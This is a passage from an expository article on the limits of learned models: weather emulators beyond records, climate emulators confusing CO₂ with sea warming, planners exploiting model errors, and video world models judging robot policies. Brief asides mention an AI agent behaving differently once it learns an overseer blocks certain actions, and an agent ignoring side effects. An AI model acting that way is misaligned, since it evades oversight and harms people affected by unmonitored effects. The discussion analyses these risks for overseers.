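Part of this advantage reflects known biases in the physics-based ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues corrected these biases with a standard statistical method, the ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models, but its Brier score for records improved by only 14%. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often, while the learned models' probabilities for records added up to within a few per cent of the number that occurred. This agreement matters more than a low average error for decisions that depend on a probability, such as when to evacuate.

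Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles and asked what happens further beyond the record. They measured the distance in local standard deviations, meaning the usual year-to-year variation in the month's most extreme value. Their main score adds up the Brier score over every temperature z above a threshold r:

S = ∫ᵣ^∞ (P(z) − o(z))² dz,

where P(z) is the forecast probability of exceeding z, and o(z) is 1 if the temperature does exceed z and 0 if not. In the example with a record of 40 °C, the honest 20% forecast costs 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 on a day that reaches 42 °C and 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 on a day that doesn't.

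In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned models scored 18.0 to 34.4% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55.1 to 61.7% better two standard deviations beyond it. These scores are weak evidence against a ceiling on the learned models' forecasts. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that far beyond the record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble also overestimated the probability of such events about eightfold, so most of the learned models' advantage came from days on which nothing extreme happened. On the 28 cases, three of the four learned models scored worse than the physics-based ensemble.

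The evidence of real skill beyond the record is better for cold. All four learned models scored better than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 cases at the same distance, and WeatherNext 2 cut the penalty by about half. Their advantage was smaller for wind. Two of the four models were about 5% worse than the ensemble at ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, and a small version of GenCast was worse at every distance and lead time.

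The choice of reference also affects the ensembles' scores. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the operational analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the heat record, though most regained it further out. Wessel and colleagues ran the reverse test, scoring models tuned to the operational analysis against ERA5, and found mixed results. They then compared forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead.

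So learned models can sometimes forecast values beyond a local record, at least for temperature. Wessel and colleagues add that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. A learned model can outperform a physics-based one and still forecast the most extreme events poorly.

### Storms removed from the training data

A local weather record may not be new to a model trained on data from the whole planet. Britain had its first 40 °C day in July 2022, but such days are common in Seville. To test whether a model can predict conditions beyond any in its training data, researchers have to control what that data includes.

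Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version on all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories. For others, they removed these storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from later years.

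All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual score did not show what was missing from their training data. But the version trained without any strong storms could not extrapolate from weak ones to forecast a Category 5 storm accurately. The versions trained without strong storms in a single ocean did better there, because they could apply what they had learned from storms elsewhere.

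Sun and colleagues call this second ability *translocation*, which they distinguish from extrapolation. It may also explain a success that Zhang and colleagues mention. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. An event can thus be unprecedented in one place but resemble events elsewhere in the training data. The successes on heat records don't show which ability the models used, because nobody removed comparable heat from the training data.

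The removal experiment used an older deterministic model, and newer models are much better at following cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared probabilistic models with ECMWF's ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. Its peak winds were still too weak, at least in the earlier part of the forecasts. The ERA5 training data also understates cyclone winds, and FGN's bias persisted after further training on the operational analysis, where the winds are stronger. The model may therefore be accurately copying training data in which the storms are too mild, rather than failing to extrapolate.

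### Two causes that always moved together

Forecasting record heat requires a model to predict a state it has not seen, but nobody has intervened in the atmosphere, and today's weather map already contains signs of the coming heat. Climate researchers often ask about interventions instead, such as what would happen if the sea were four degrees warmer or the air held four times as much carbon dioxide. A model that passes every test on record-breaking weather may still answer these questions incorrectly.

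The Ai2 Climate Emulator, or ACE, is a learned model that imitates a physics-based climate model called SHiELD and runs far faster. It takes sea surface temperature and CO₂ concentration as inputs and predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO₂* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) explains why two earlier versions failed on what-if questions. One was trained on simulations of the period since 1940, in which the sea warmed as CO₂ rose. The other was trained on climates that had fully adjusted to one, two or four times a recent CO₂ level, so warmer seas always came with more CO₂.

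The problem is the one that the thermostat's log posed. Let s be the warming of the sea, and let c be the warming that usually accompanies a given rise in CO₂. If s = c throughout the data, then the rule

air warming = w·s + (1 − w)·c

fits equally well for any weight w. Now warm the sea by 4 °C and leave CO₂ alone. The rule predicts a warming of 4w, which could be anything from 0 to 4 °C even if w is only allowed to lie between 0 and 1.

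ACE gave too much weight to CO₂. When researchers gave the historical version the real sea temperatures from 1980 to 2020 but held CO₂ at its 1979 level, it predicted that near-surface air would warm by only about 0.3 °C, much less than in SHiELD. When they warmed the sea by 4 °C, the emulator predicted slight warming over the oceans and cooling over land.

The version trained on climates that had already adjusted to their CO₂ level failed when CO₂ quadrupled abruptly. In SHiELD, the upper atmosphere cools over about two months and the lower atmosphere warms slowly, because the sea takes years to heat up. In the emulator, almost everything except the sea jumped towards its final state. The lower atmosphere finished adjusting in about 90 days, and rainfall dropped by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times too much. The emulator had learned which atmosphere goes with which CO₂ level, but its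 training data didn't include the transition between them.

Both versions had passed demanding tests. The first reproduced historical years that its developers had held out. The second reproduced the climate at three times the recent CO₂ level, which was missing from its training data, and did reasonably well on a 70-year simulation in which CO₂ rose by 2% a year. In all these tests, sea temperature and CO₂ moved together, so a model that confused their effects could pass.

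### Nine short simulations

The repair was to break the link. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine more times for five years each. In every run the sea warmed by 1 °C a year, while the CO₂ concentration jumped to a new random value every 30 days:

X = 2ⁿ X₀, with n drawn uniformly between −2 and 2.

The central value X₀ was one, two or four times the recent level, with three runs for each. The runs supplied what engineers call excitation, because CO₂ ranged from a quarter of the recent level to 16 times that level regardless of conditions in the sea.

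To check that the new data made the difference, the researchers compared models trained on the same total of 90 simulated years, about a quarter less than either earlier version had used. One mix had 45 years of historical climate and 45 of adjusted climates. The other had 30 of each, plus 30 from the random-CO₂ runs. The researchers trained models on each mix with and without a constraint that forces the model to conserve energy, and started each of the four combinations from two sets of random weights.

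| Test | Without random-CO₂ data | With random-CO₂ data |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ held at its 1979 level | Surface reasonable, upper atmosphere too cold | Both accurate |
| Sea 4 °C warmer | Better than the old version, still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 °C |
| CO₂ quadrupled, first 90 days | Adjusts too fast | Matches SHiELD closely |
| CO₂ quadrupled, ten years | Doesn't reach the right climate | Reaches it |

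The first row shows that mild tests can mislead. A developer who had tried only that intervention might have thought the problem was nearly solved, because the model without the new data got the surface temperature about right.

Without the random-CO₂ data, the energy constraint slowed the model's response to quadrupled CO₂, but not enough. With those data, the model roughly conserved energy even without the constraint. Conserving energy limits how much the atmosphere as a whole can warm in a step, but it doesn't determine how much of the warming comes from the sea and how much from CO₂.

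The new runs also contained much higher and lower CO₂ levels than the other data. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in the upper atmosphere to that wider range. The range less easily explains the result for the warmer sea, because CO₂ stayed at historical levels in that test and only its combination with the sea temperature was unusual.

The repaired model can still become unstable. Of four runs, each lasting a thousand years at a constant CO₂ level, three remained stable. In the fourth, the upper atmosphere lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The cause is unknown, though further tests suggested that the random-CO₂ data were not mainly responsible.

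A larger limitation is that this remedy needs a simulator. Clark and colleagues could set CO₂ to any value because they used SHiELD to simulate the Earth, but their emulator inherits SHiELD's errors about the real climate. Observations of the real Earth include no months in which CO₂ quadrupled while the sea stayed cold. They leave to future work whether a model can match observations better than physics-based models do and also respond sensibly to such changes.

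### An ocean under a different orbit

One can also test a model's response without leaving the range of its training data. Six thousand years ago, in the middle of the Holocene, the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate and gave it the sunlight, winds and heat flow of a mid-Holocene simulation. The seasonal pattern was new to the emulator, but within each region they examined, no more than 0.01% of the temperatures and salinities fell outside the range of the training simulation.

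The emulator mostly reproduced the pattern of the change but underestimated its size. Its predicted change in the seasonal temperature range of the upper 500 metres of the Pacific had a correlation of 0.87 with the true change, but only 66% of the true amplitude. An emulator trained on the mid-Holocene simulation and tested on the same difference had a correlation of 0.89 and 72% of the amplitude. When each emulator simulated the climate it had trained on, the difference between the two had 103% of the true amplitude, so the shortfall appeared only when an emulator had to respond to a change.

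The heat flow and winds come from the target simulation, so they might be enough to predict the ocean's state on their own. To test this, Subel and Zanna trained two simpler models that infer the ocean's state from these inputs without using its earlier state. On the seasonal change, their correlations were only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves. But it missed the slow changes in the deep ocean, and its total response was close to the sum of its responses to each input separately.

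The pre-industrial emulator got worse at predicting the mid-Holocene response late in training, and Subel and Zanna report their results from an earlier stage. They conclude that a low squared error in the training climate doesn't guarantee the right response to a new one. This emulator could be used to predict which regions will warm, but its amplitudes aren't reliable enough for sizing a flood defence.

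### When people respond to the rule

The economy is harder to model than the atmosphere because people, unlike the atmosphere, change their behaviour when a policy is announced. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy can't be trusted to predict the effects of another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

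Suppose that output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

y = 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where y is the extra output in per cent, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. For decades the central bank aims at 2%, misses by small random amounts, and everyone expects 2%. A model trained on these records learns that y = 0.5(π − 2), which is exactly right for as long as the policy lasts. It would even be right about a single surprise. If inflation jumped to 6% without warning, output would rise by 2%.

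Now the bank adopts 6% as its permanent inflation target. The learned model predicts 2% more output every year. But people soon expect 6% inflation (πᵉ = 6), so the extra output disappears.

The random misses in this example play the same role as the random flips of the heater, but they aren't enough to predict the effect of a new rule. They only show what an unexpected action does under the old one. Expectations are part of the system's state and depend on the rule, and they never changed in the records. The same problem arises with an AI agent that behaves differently once it learns that an overseer blocks certain actions. Even an accurate model of its past behaviour would describe an agent that did not expect to be blocked.

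One solution is to collect data recorded under several policies, so that expectations vary too. The other is to use a *structural model*, which is meant to describe people's aims and how they form expectations, on the assumption that these stay the same when the policy changes. A structural model can also generate training data for policies that no country has tried, much as SHiELD did for combinations of sea temperature and CO₂.

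A learned model trained on such data would inherit the structural model's assumptions, just as ACE inherits SHiELD's errors. If the structural model is wrong about how people form expectations, the learned model will be too. Testing it on more simulated data would not expose the error, because a simulation's result for an untried policy depends on what its builders assumed about how people would respond.

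## What happens when a planner searches a learned model?

Climate researchers and economists use a model to explore a few chosen what-if questions and study the results. A *planner* is a program that runs thousands of candidate action sequences through a model and acts on the one with the best predicted result. Model errors do more damage when a planner uses the model, because they can grow over each simulated sequence and because the search favours plans whose results the model overestimates.

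### How a small error grows

Suppose a model's prediction is off by at most ε after one step, whatever the starting state. Suppose also that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart one step later if both receive the same action. Let e(h) be the distance between the predicted and true states after h steps of a rollout. The next step stretches this distance to at most L e(h) and adds a new error of at most ε, so

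e(h + 1) ≤ L e(h) + ε.

A rollout that starts from the true state has e(0) = 0. Its error is then at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after H steps

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH if L = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Stretch factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
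| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |

The room with the heater has L = 0.9, because it loses a tenth of any temperature difference at each step. For a given sequence of heater settings, a model that is off by 0.01 °C per step will never be off by more than 0.1 °C. The unstable system x′ = 1.2x + u is in the bottom row.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound for systems with randomness. L can be the stretch factor of either the model or the true system, whichever is smaller, and the bound is tight for linear systems without randomness. Keeping the model's L low therefore limits how much errors grow. But if the true system is unstable, a model with a low L can't match it closely everywhere, so ε will be larger.

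The bound also requires the one-step error to stay below ε in every state the rollout reaches, including states that only the model's own mistakes produce. Robot video models often fail this condition. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned to continue real footage but has to continue its own output during a rollout. Within seconds, a bowl on the table turns into a blob. They trained the model further on its own rollouts, rewarding the continuations that came closest to the recorded video, and human raters preferred the new rollouts 80% of the time. But this training needs a recording to compare with, so it only covers action sequences a robot has already carried out.

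### From errors in states to errors in value

Planners usually compare plans by their expected reward. The *value* V of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter.

The *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a model's estimate of V can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's expected rewards are off by at most ε_R, and the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T. Then for every policy

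|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²),

where V̂ is the model's estimate. The error in the dynamics is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon.

Take a model with the right rewards that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, so that ε_T = 0.02. For γ = 0.9, values can be as high as 10 and the lemma allows an error of 0.9. For γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100 and the lemma allows an error of 99, which guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr prove a better bound:

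|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The newer bound gives 0.83 and 49.7 in these two cases. The older proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. The newer proof uses the share still correctly placed, which is at least 0.99^t after t steps.

This bound can't be tightened, because a simple system reaches it. The system earns a reward of 1 at every step until it falls into a state with no reward and no way out. If the true chance of falling is 1% per step and the model puts it at zero, the model predicts a value of 100 when the true value is about 50. An overseer would want to know about this kind of error, but a test of one-step predictions can easily miss it.

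The lemma bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its true value. If a planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, because the model's value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. The lemma also requires a limit on the model's error for every state and action, whereas developers usually measure average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses average error but adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. This term is rarely small, because a planner is meant to find a better policy than the one that collected the data.

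### Why search finds the errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimate for any particular plan is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. Because the plans are equally good, that is the one with the largest positive error, which is 3.2 on average. An error above 3 occurs about once in 740 draws, so 1,000 plans usually include at least one.

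Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, the winner among three alternatives looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. With a million plans, the overestimate grows to about 4.9 standard deviations, so a more thorough search makes the forecast for the chosen plan less accurate.

When all the plans are equally good, prediction errors affect only the forecast of the chosen plan's value. The planner also makes worse choices if the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose the 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and add a familiar plan that is worth 2 and that the model predicts without error. The planner will almost always choose one of the unfamiliar plans, which will have a predicted value of about 3.2 and an actual value of 0.

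In real models, plans that begin with the same steps share the same errors, so the errors in 1,000 plans may amount to far fewer independent draws. But many planners improve a plan by small adjustments, which can lead them towards the model's errors. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this by treating the outcome of a recorded action as the goal and searching for nearby actions that the model scored as better. The search found such actions, but in reality they led to outcomes farther from the goal. Adding a training penalty for these false improvements led to better plans.

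*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how much the predicted reward of executed plans exceeded the reward received. Every planner's predictions were too high, by 2.20 to 2.44 for 20-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The planner that combined gradients with sampling overestimated reward no more than one that only sampled plans at random. Part of the excess comes from the method's deliberately high estimate of rewards after the plan ends, not from the search.

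*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are hard to rule out. It calls a model exploitable if the model predicts that one policy is better than another when it is actually worse. If policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's predicted value but lowers its true value, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists, the model must be one of the two exceptions. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

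The reversed pair may differ too little to matter, so the paper also calculates how large the reversal can be. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, reality and the model can't disagree about two policies by more than g each as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = ½[(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)].

For δ = 0.01 and g = 1, the largest reward available in one step, H is 11. At an effective horizon of 100, a policy that is really almost 50 points worse than another could score almost 50 points better under the model.

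### Shorter rollouts and frequent replanning

Short rollouts leave errors less time to grow, which is why some researchers kept them below about ten steps, according to the 2022 survey. But the planner then needs another way to estimate what happens after the rollout ends, usually a *value function*, a network that predicts future reward from the current state. That network can also be too optimistic. Short rollouts also leave out later events, so a ten-step rollout will not show a harm that appears after 20 steps. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds a similar limit in planning, where a model can guide the planner only when the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

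Another defence, called *model predictive control*, is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the new state, and plan again. Each new rollout starts from the true state, so errors from earlier rollouts don't carry over. However, each action still depends on a full rollout, and the planner may make the same mistake every time. Replanning also can't undo an irreversible first action, such as deleting a folder that has no backup.

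### Penalties for uncertain regions

A planner can also avoid regions where the model is unreliable. A common measure of uncertainty, U(s, a), is the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. Two methods from 2020 established this approach for policies that must learn from recorded data alone. MOPO, as *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) explains, penalises uncertainty in the model. In effect it replaces the predicted reward r with

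r − λU(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL treats highly uncertain transitions as leading to a state that the policy can never leave.

In the example with the familiar plan, a penalty of 1 on every unfamiliar plan isn't enough, because at least one of them would still look better than the familiar plan about three times in four. A penalty of 3 would almost always be enough. The right penalty depends on how many plans the planner considers and how uncertain the model is. The penalty also relies on the models disagreeing where they are wrong, which a later section examines.

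Penalties rule out good options along with bad ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the data. With a large enough penalty, the policy always plays the familiar machine, even if the other pays far more. An overseer may still prefer a policy that errs toward familiar options.

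Their own method, NEUBAY, has no penalty. It trains 100 models, picks one at random for each rollout, and trains a policy with memory so it can try unfamiliar actions and adapt to what it finds. A rollout stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the training data. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some, at least 512.

These long rollouts were essential. When the researchers lowered the limit on disagreement, so that rollouts stopped much sooner, the average score on simulated walking and running fell from 80.1 to 22.5. After H steps, the value function's estimate is weighted by γ^H. For γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 250, so a long rollout relies much less on an estimate that tends to be too high.

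The table compares the scores of NEUBAY and the best pessimistic method that uses a model. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. MOPO scored 70.3 on the first row.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Best pessimistic method | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| Maze navigation | 6 | 64.9 | 28.8 |

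NEUBAY did best on poor data and on data with moderate coverage. When the data came from decent policies but covered few alternatives, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. On one of these, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Recordings of a well-behaved AI agent would probably have the same narrow coverage, which favours pessimism.

These scores probably overstate how well any of the methods would work in practice. Ni and colleagues tuned their settings by testing policies in the true environment, and say that this is common in the field. Someone who needs a model because real trials are too dangerous can't tune settings this way.

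Some methods correct the model or its estimates instead. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) asks people which of two imagined rollouts looks more realistic and retrains the model on their answers, concentrating on regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. This reduced exploitation in several simple environments. The method relies on people noticing the errors, which is easy when an object vanishes but hard when a block slides down a slope slightly too fast.

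Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true values vary across plans as much as the errors do, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the average. This removes the bias from the forecast, but it can change the ranking of plans only when some estimates are more uncertain than others, because the correction pulls those further towards the average. The size of the correction depends on how large the model's errors are, which is hardest to know for plans unlike the data.

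### Reusing the luck of a recorded episode

A planner that simulates every future from scratch has to predict every random event, including those that no action affects. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded episode instead. Its *counterfactual world model* takes a recorded step and an alternative action, and predicts what that action would have led to under the same random influences.

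They use it to train policies by *policy gradient*, a method that makes actions more likely if they did better than some baseline. For m trajectories from the same state, the estimated direction of improvement is

(1/m) Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ) zⱼ.

Here Gⱼ is the total reward of trajectory j, the baseline bⱼ is the average reward of the other m − 1 trajectories, and zⱼ is the change to the policy's parameters that would make the action in trajectory j more likely. The full estimator sums these terms over the steps of an episode. An existing method draws all m trajectories independently, whereas the new method, REINFORCE Look Back, uses one real trajectory and makes the other m − 1 counterfactual versions of it.

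Suppose jumping earns one point more than standing still, and luck adds or subtracts points with a standard deviation of 10. If the two trajectories have independent luck, the difference between their scores averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 14. If they share their luck, the difference is exactly 1.

Recorded data usually isn't enough to answer strict counterfactuals, but Kim and colleagues prove that their estimator is right on average under any account of the randomness that reproduces the true transition probabilities. In the earlier example with U and 1 − U, the difference between the two actions is always zero in the first world and varies between −1 and 1 in the second, but it averages zero in both. An accident investigator, who needs the answer for a single case, can't rely on an average.

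The method reduces noise when luck affects all actions in much the same way. Let σ_luck measure how much luck changes the average reward across actions, and σ_inter how much it changes the advantage of one action over that average. The estimate is less noisy than with independent trajectories whenever

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter,

which for m = 4 means that σ_luck must be about 3.8 times as large. Kim and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one when the environment is more complicated than the effects of the actions.

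The proofs assume that the random influences are independent from one step to the next. A worn heater would violate this, because the wear carries over between steps. The proofs also assume exact counterfactuals, and with a learned model the estimate can be biased in proportion to the model's error in predicting rewards. Kim and colleagues show that more data shrink this bias, but they assume that the training data cover the situations the alternative actions lead to, so poor coverage remains a problem.

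Training such a model directly requires pairs of outcomes with the same randomness, which usually means having a simulator. The researchers also tried a method that needs only ordinary recordings. They ran a video model backwards to infer the noise behind a recorded frame, then forwards with a different action. They tested this on Chrome's dinosaur game, which suits the method unusually well because obstacles appear regardless of what the player does. Over 15 training runs, the resulting policies hit 3.77% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.89% for policies trained with independent rollouts from an ordinary model. The standard deviation across the ordinary model's runs was 14 percentage points, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the difference.

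### Why good plans don't prove a good model

A planner can succeed with a model that is badly wrong about everything its task doesn't depend on. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task. The others describe features such as colours and moving distractions.

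The researchers added noise to a perfect model's predictions and compared two noisy versions with almost the same total error. When all the noise was in the irrelevant numbers, the planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as with the perfect model. When most of it was in the relevant numbers, the planner succeeded in only 37%, even though it replanned after every step. Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. In another version of the task, one of the colours determined which of two goals was safe, so errors in predicting that colour now mattered. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded only for finishing its work could plan well with a model that is wrong about side effects.

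Low prediction error doesn't guarantee good plans. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a planner reached the goal in 54% of episodes with the least accurate of three versions of a model, and in 12% with the most accurate. The versions also differed in how much history they received, so accuracy may not have caused the gap in success rates.

Carrying out the planner's chosen plans can also expose those that the model overrates, but not the rejected plans that it underrates. As with the wildfire commander's forecasts, nobody can check the prediction for an option that wasn't tried.

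The game-playing system MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching a learned model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on three simpler games and found that the model's errors were larger for action sequences that the agent's policy was less likely to choose. MuZero normally uses that policy to guide its search. When the researchers removed this guidance and relied on the model alone, planning failed completely in two of the games, Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the guidance keeps the search close to actions for which the model is accurate. An overseer who used such a model to check an unusual action would be relying on it where it is least accurate.

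## Can a learned model judge a robot policy before it is deployed?

A planner searches a learned model for action sequences that score well, so it tends to find sequences whose scores are too high. A finished robot policy chooses its actions without using the model, so testing the policy in a learned simulator should be safer than planning with one, unless developers test hundreds of versions and keep the one with the highest score. Simulated testing is attractive because real trials need someone to supervise the robot and reset the scene. Ma and colleagues cite the robot policy OpenVLA, whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials.

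### How the test works

Their benchmark, WMBench, has a four-step procedure.

1. Run several versions of a policy on a real robot, film the trials, and have people label each one a success or a failure.
2. Train a video model on other recordings, keeping the test scenes out.
3. Show the policy the first frame of a test scene. The policy picks an action, the model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy picks its next action from those generated images. Repeat until the task ends.
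4. Judge the generated videos and compare the verdicts with the real trials.

This is a *closed-loop* test. Errors accumulate as in any rollout, but here they also change what the policy does. If the model draws a mug two centimetres too far left, the policy will reach too far left. The rollouts are also long. In *ProWorld* (2026), most tasks need more than 80 exchanges between the policy and the model.

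Many studies, such as *Hydra-0* (2026), use *replay* instead. They record the actions a policy took in a real trial and feed them to the model, so the policy never sees a generated image. Replay checks whether the model predicts the consequences of given actions. But it needs a recording of a real trial, whose outcome is already known, so it can validate the model but can't test a policy that has never run. The recorded actions may also reveal the outcome. A robot that misses a cup often goes back for it, so a second attempt in the recording strongly suggests that the first failed.

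Feeding predictions back to the controller doesn't guarantee a better test. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compares six methods of estimating a robot's state from its sensors. Replay's ranking of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.853 with their ranking in the full control loop, compared with 0.743 for rollouts that fed predictions back to the controller. The paper's explanation is that a simulated loop can include the controller but give it sensor updates on a different schedule from the real robot's.

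The model that scores the videos adds errors of its own. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score videos from 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 mean that the video has the same outcome as the real trial and 0 and 1 mean that it doesn't. On more than 5,000 videos, the model gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one point 99.2% of the time. The second figure counts a 2 from the model and a 1 from a person as close, even though they disagree about the outcome, which matters most. Automatic measures of picture quality can favor worse models. Models with more stable backgrounds tended to get lower human scores (a correlation of −0.45), partly because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background.

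### A correlation of 0.983 from six policies

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most favourable evidence. The researchers took six general-purpose policies from the leaderboard of RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots, and used the same 90 sessions for each (540 evaluations in total). Their model, HF-WM, generated a video of each evaluation from the first image and the recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and were off by 2.41 percentage points on average. The predicted ranking matched the real one except that it tied two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

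The correlation rests on six points, one for each policy. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. Here z is 2.38 and the standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for z runs from 1.25 to 3.51. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.85 and 0.998. The 540 evaluations make each point more precise, but they don't add any points. Even 0.85 would be useful for telling a good policy from a bad one, though much less so for choosing between two good ones. The formula also treats the policies as a random sample, which six entries from a leaderboard are not.

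The error of 2.41 points is smaller than the difference one would expect from repeating the real trials. If a policy succeeds 30% of the time, two independent sets of 90 trials will differ by about five points on average. Replay can do better because it reuses actions from the trials it is compared with, including the effects of chance on those actions. A closed-loop test of a new policy doesn't have this advantage.

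A small error in success rates can also hide many mistakes about individual episodes, because false successes cancel out missed ones. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) describes a replay test of seven policies over 105 episodes. The model's success rates were off by an average of 4.76 points, yet it reproduced only a third of the real successes. The published percentages imply that nine episodes really succeeded, and that the model predicted success in three of those and in seven that failed. Successes were so rare that predicting failure for every episode would have given an average error of only 8.6 points.

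### Grasps that miss and succeed anyway

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical invented success, in which the gripper closes without catching an object, but the object still rises when the arm lifts. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the object the robot reaches for nearly always rises with the gripper. A model that has learned "the object rises when the gripper does" will fit those recordings almost as well as one that has learned "the object rises if the gripper is holding it". The effect of a missed grasp is therefore barely identifiable from such data, like the heater's effect in the thermostat's log.

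Written instructions can add to the optimism because they describe the desired outcome. Tu and colleagues found that generated scenes sometimes followed the text instead of the robot's actions, so they used the same neutral sentence for every robot video. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives the instruction only to the policy.

For an overseer, a wrongly predicted success is usually worse than a wrongly predicted failure, because it can lead them to approve a bad policy. *WALL-SS* (2026) measures how often this happens in a closed loop by running the same policies on a real robot and in its model, with 600 matched pairs of trials. Of the 332 trials that failed on the robot, 45 (13.6%) succeeded in the model.

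DreamTrue addresses this by training the video model on actions that nobody took. The researchers take a recorded movement, change where the gripper ends up, and calculate the joint angles that would bring it there. The altered movement was never filmed, so they can't compare the model's video with real footage. But some errors, such as a floating object, are visible without a comparison. The researchers had people mark such errors in tens of thousands of generated videos, trained a second model to detect them, and used reinforcement learning to reward the video model for avoiding them.

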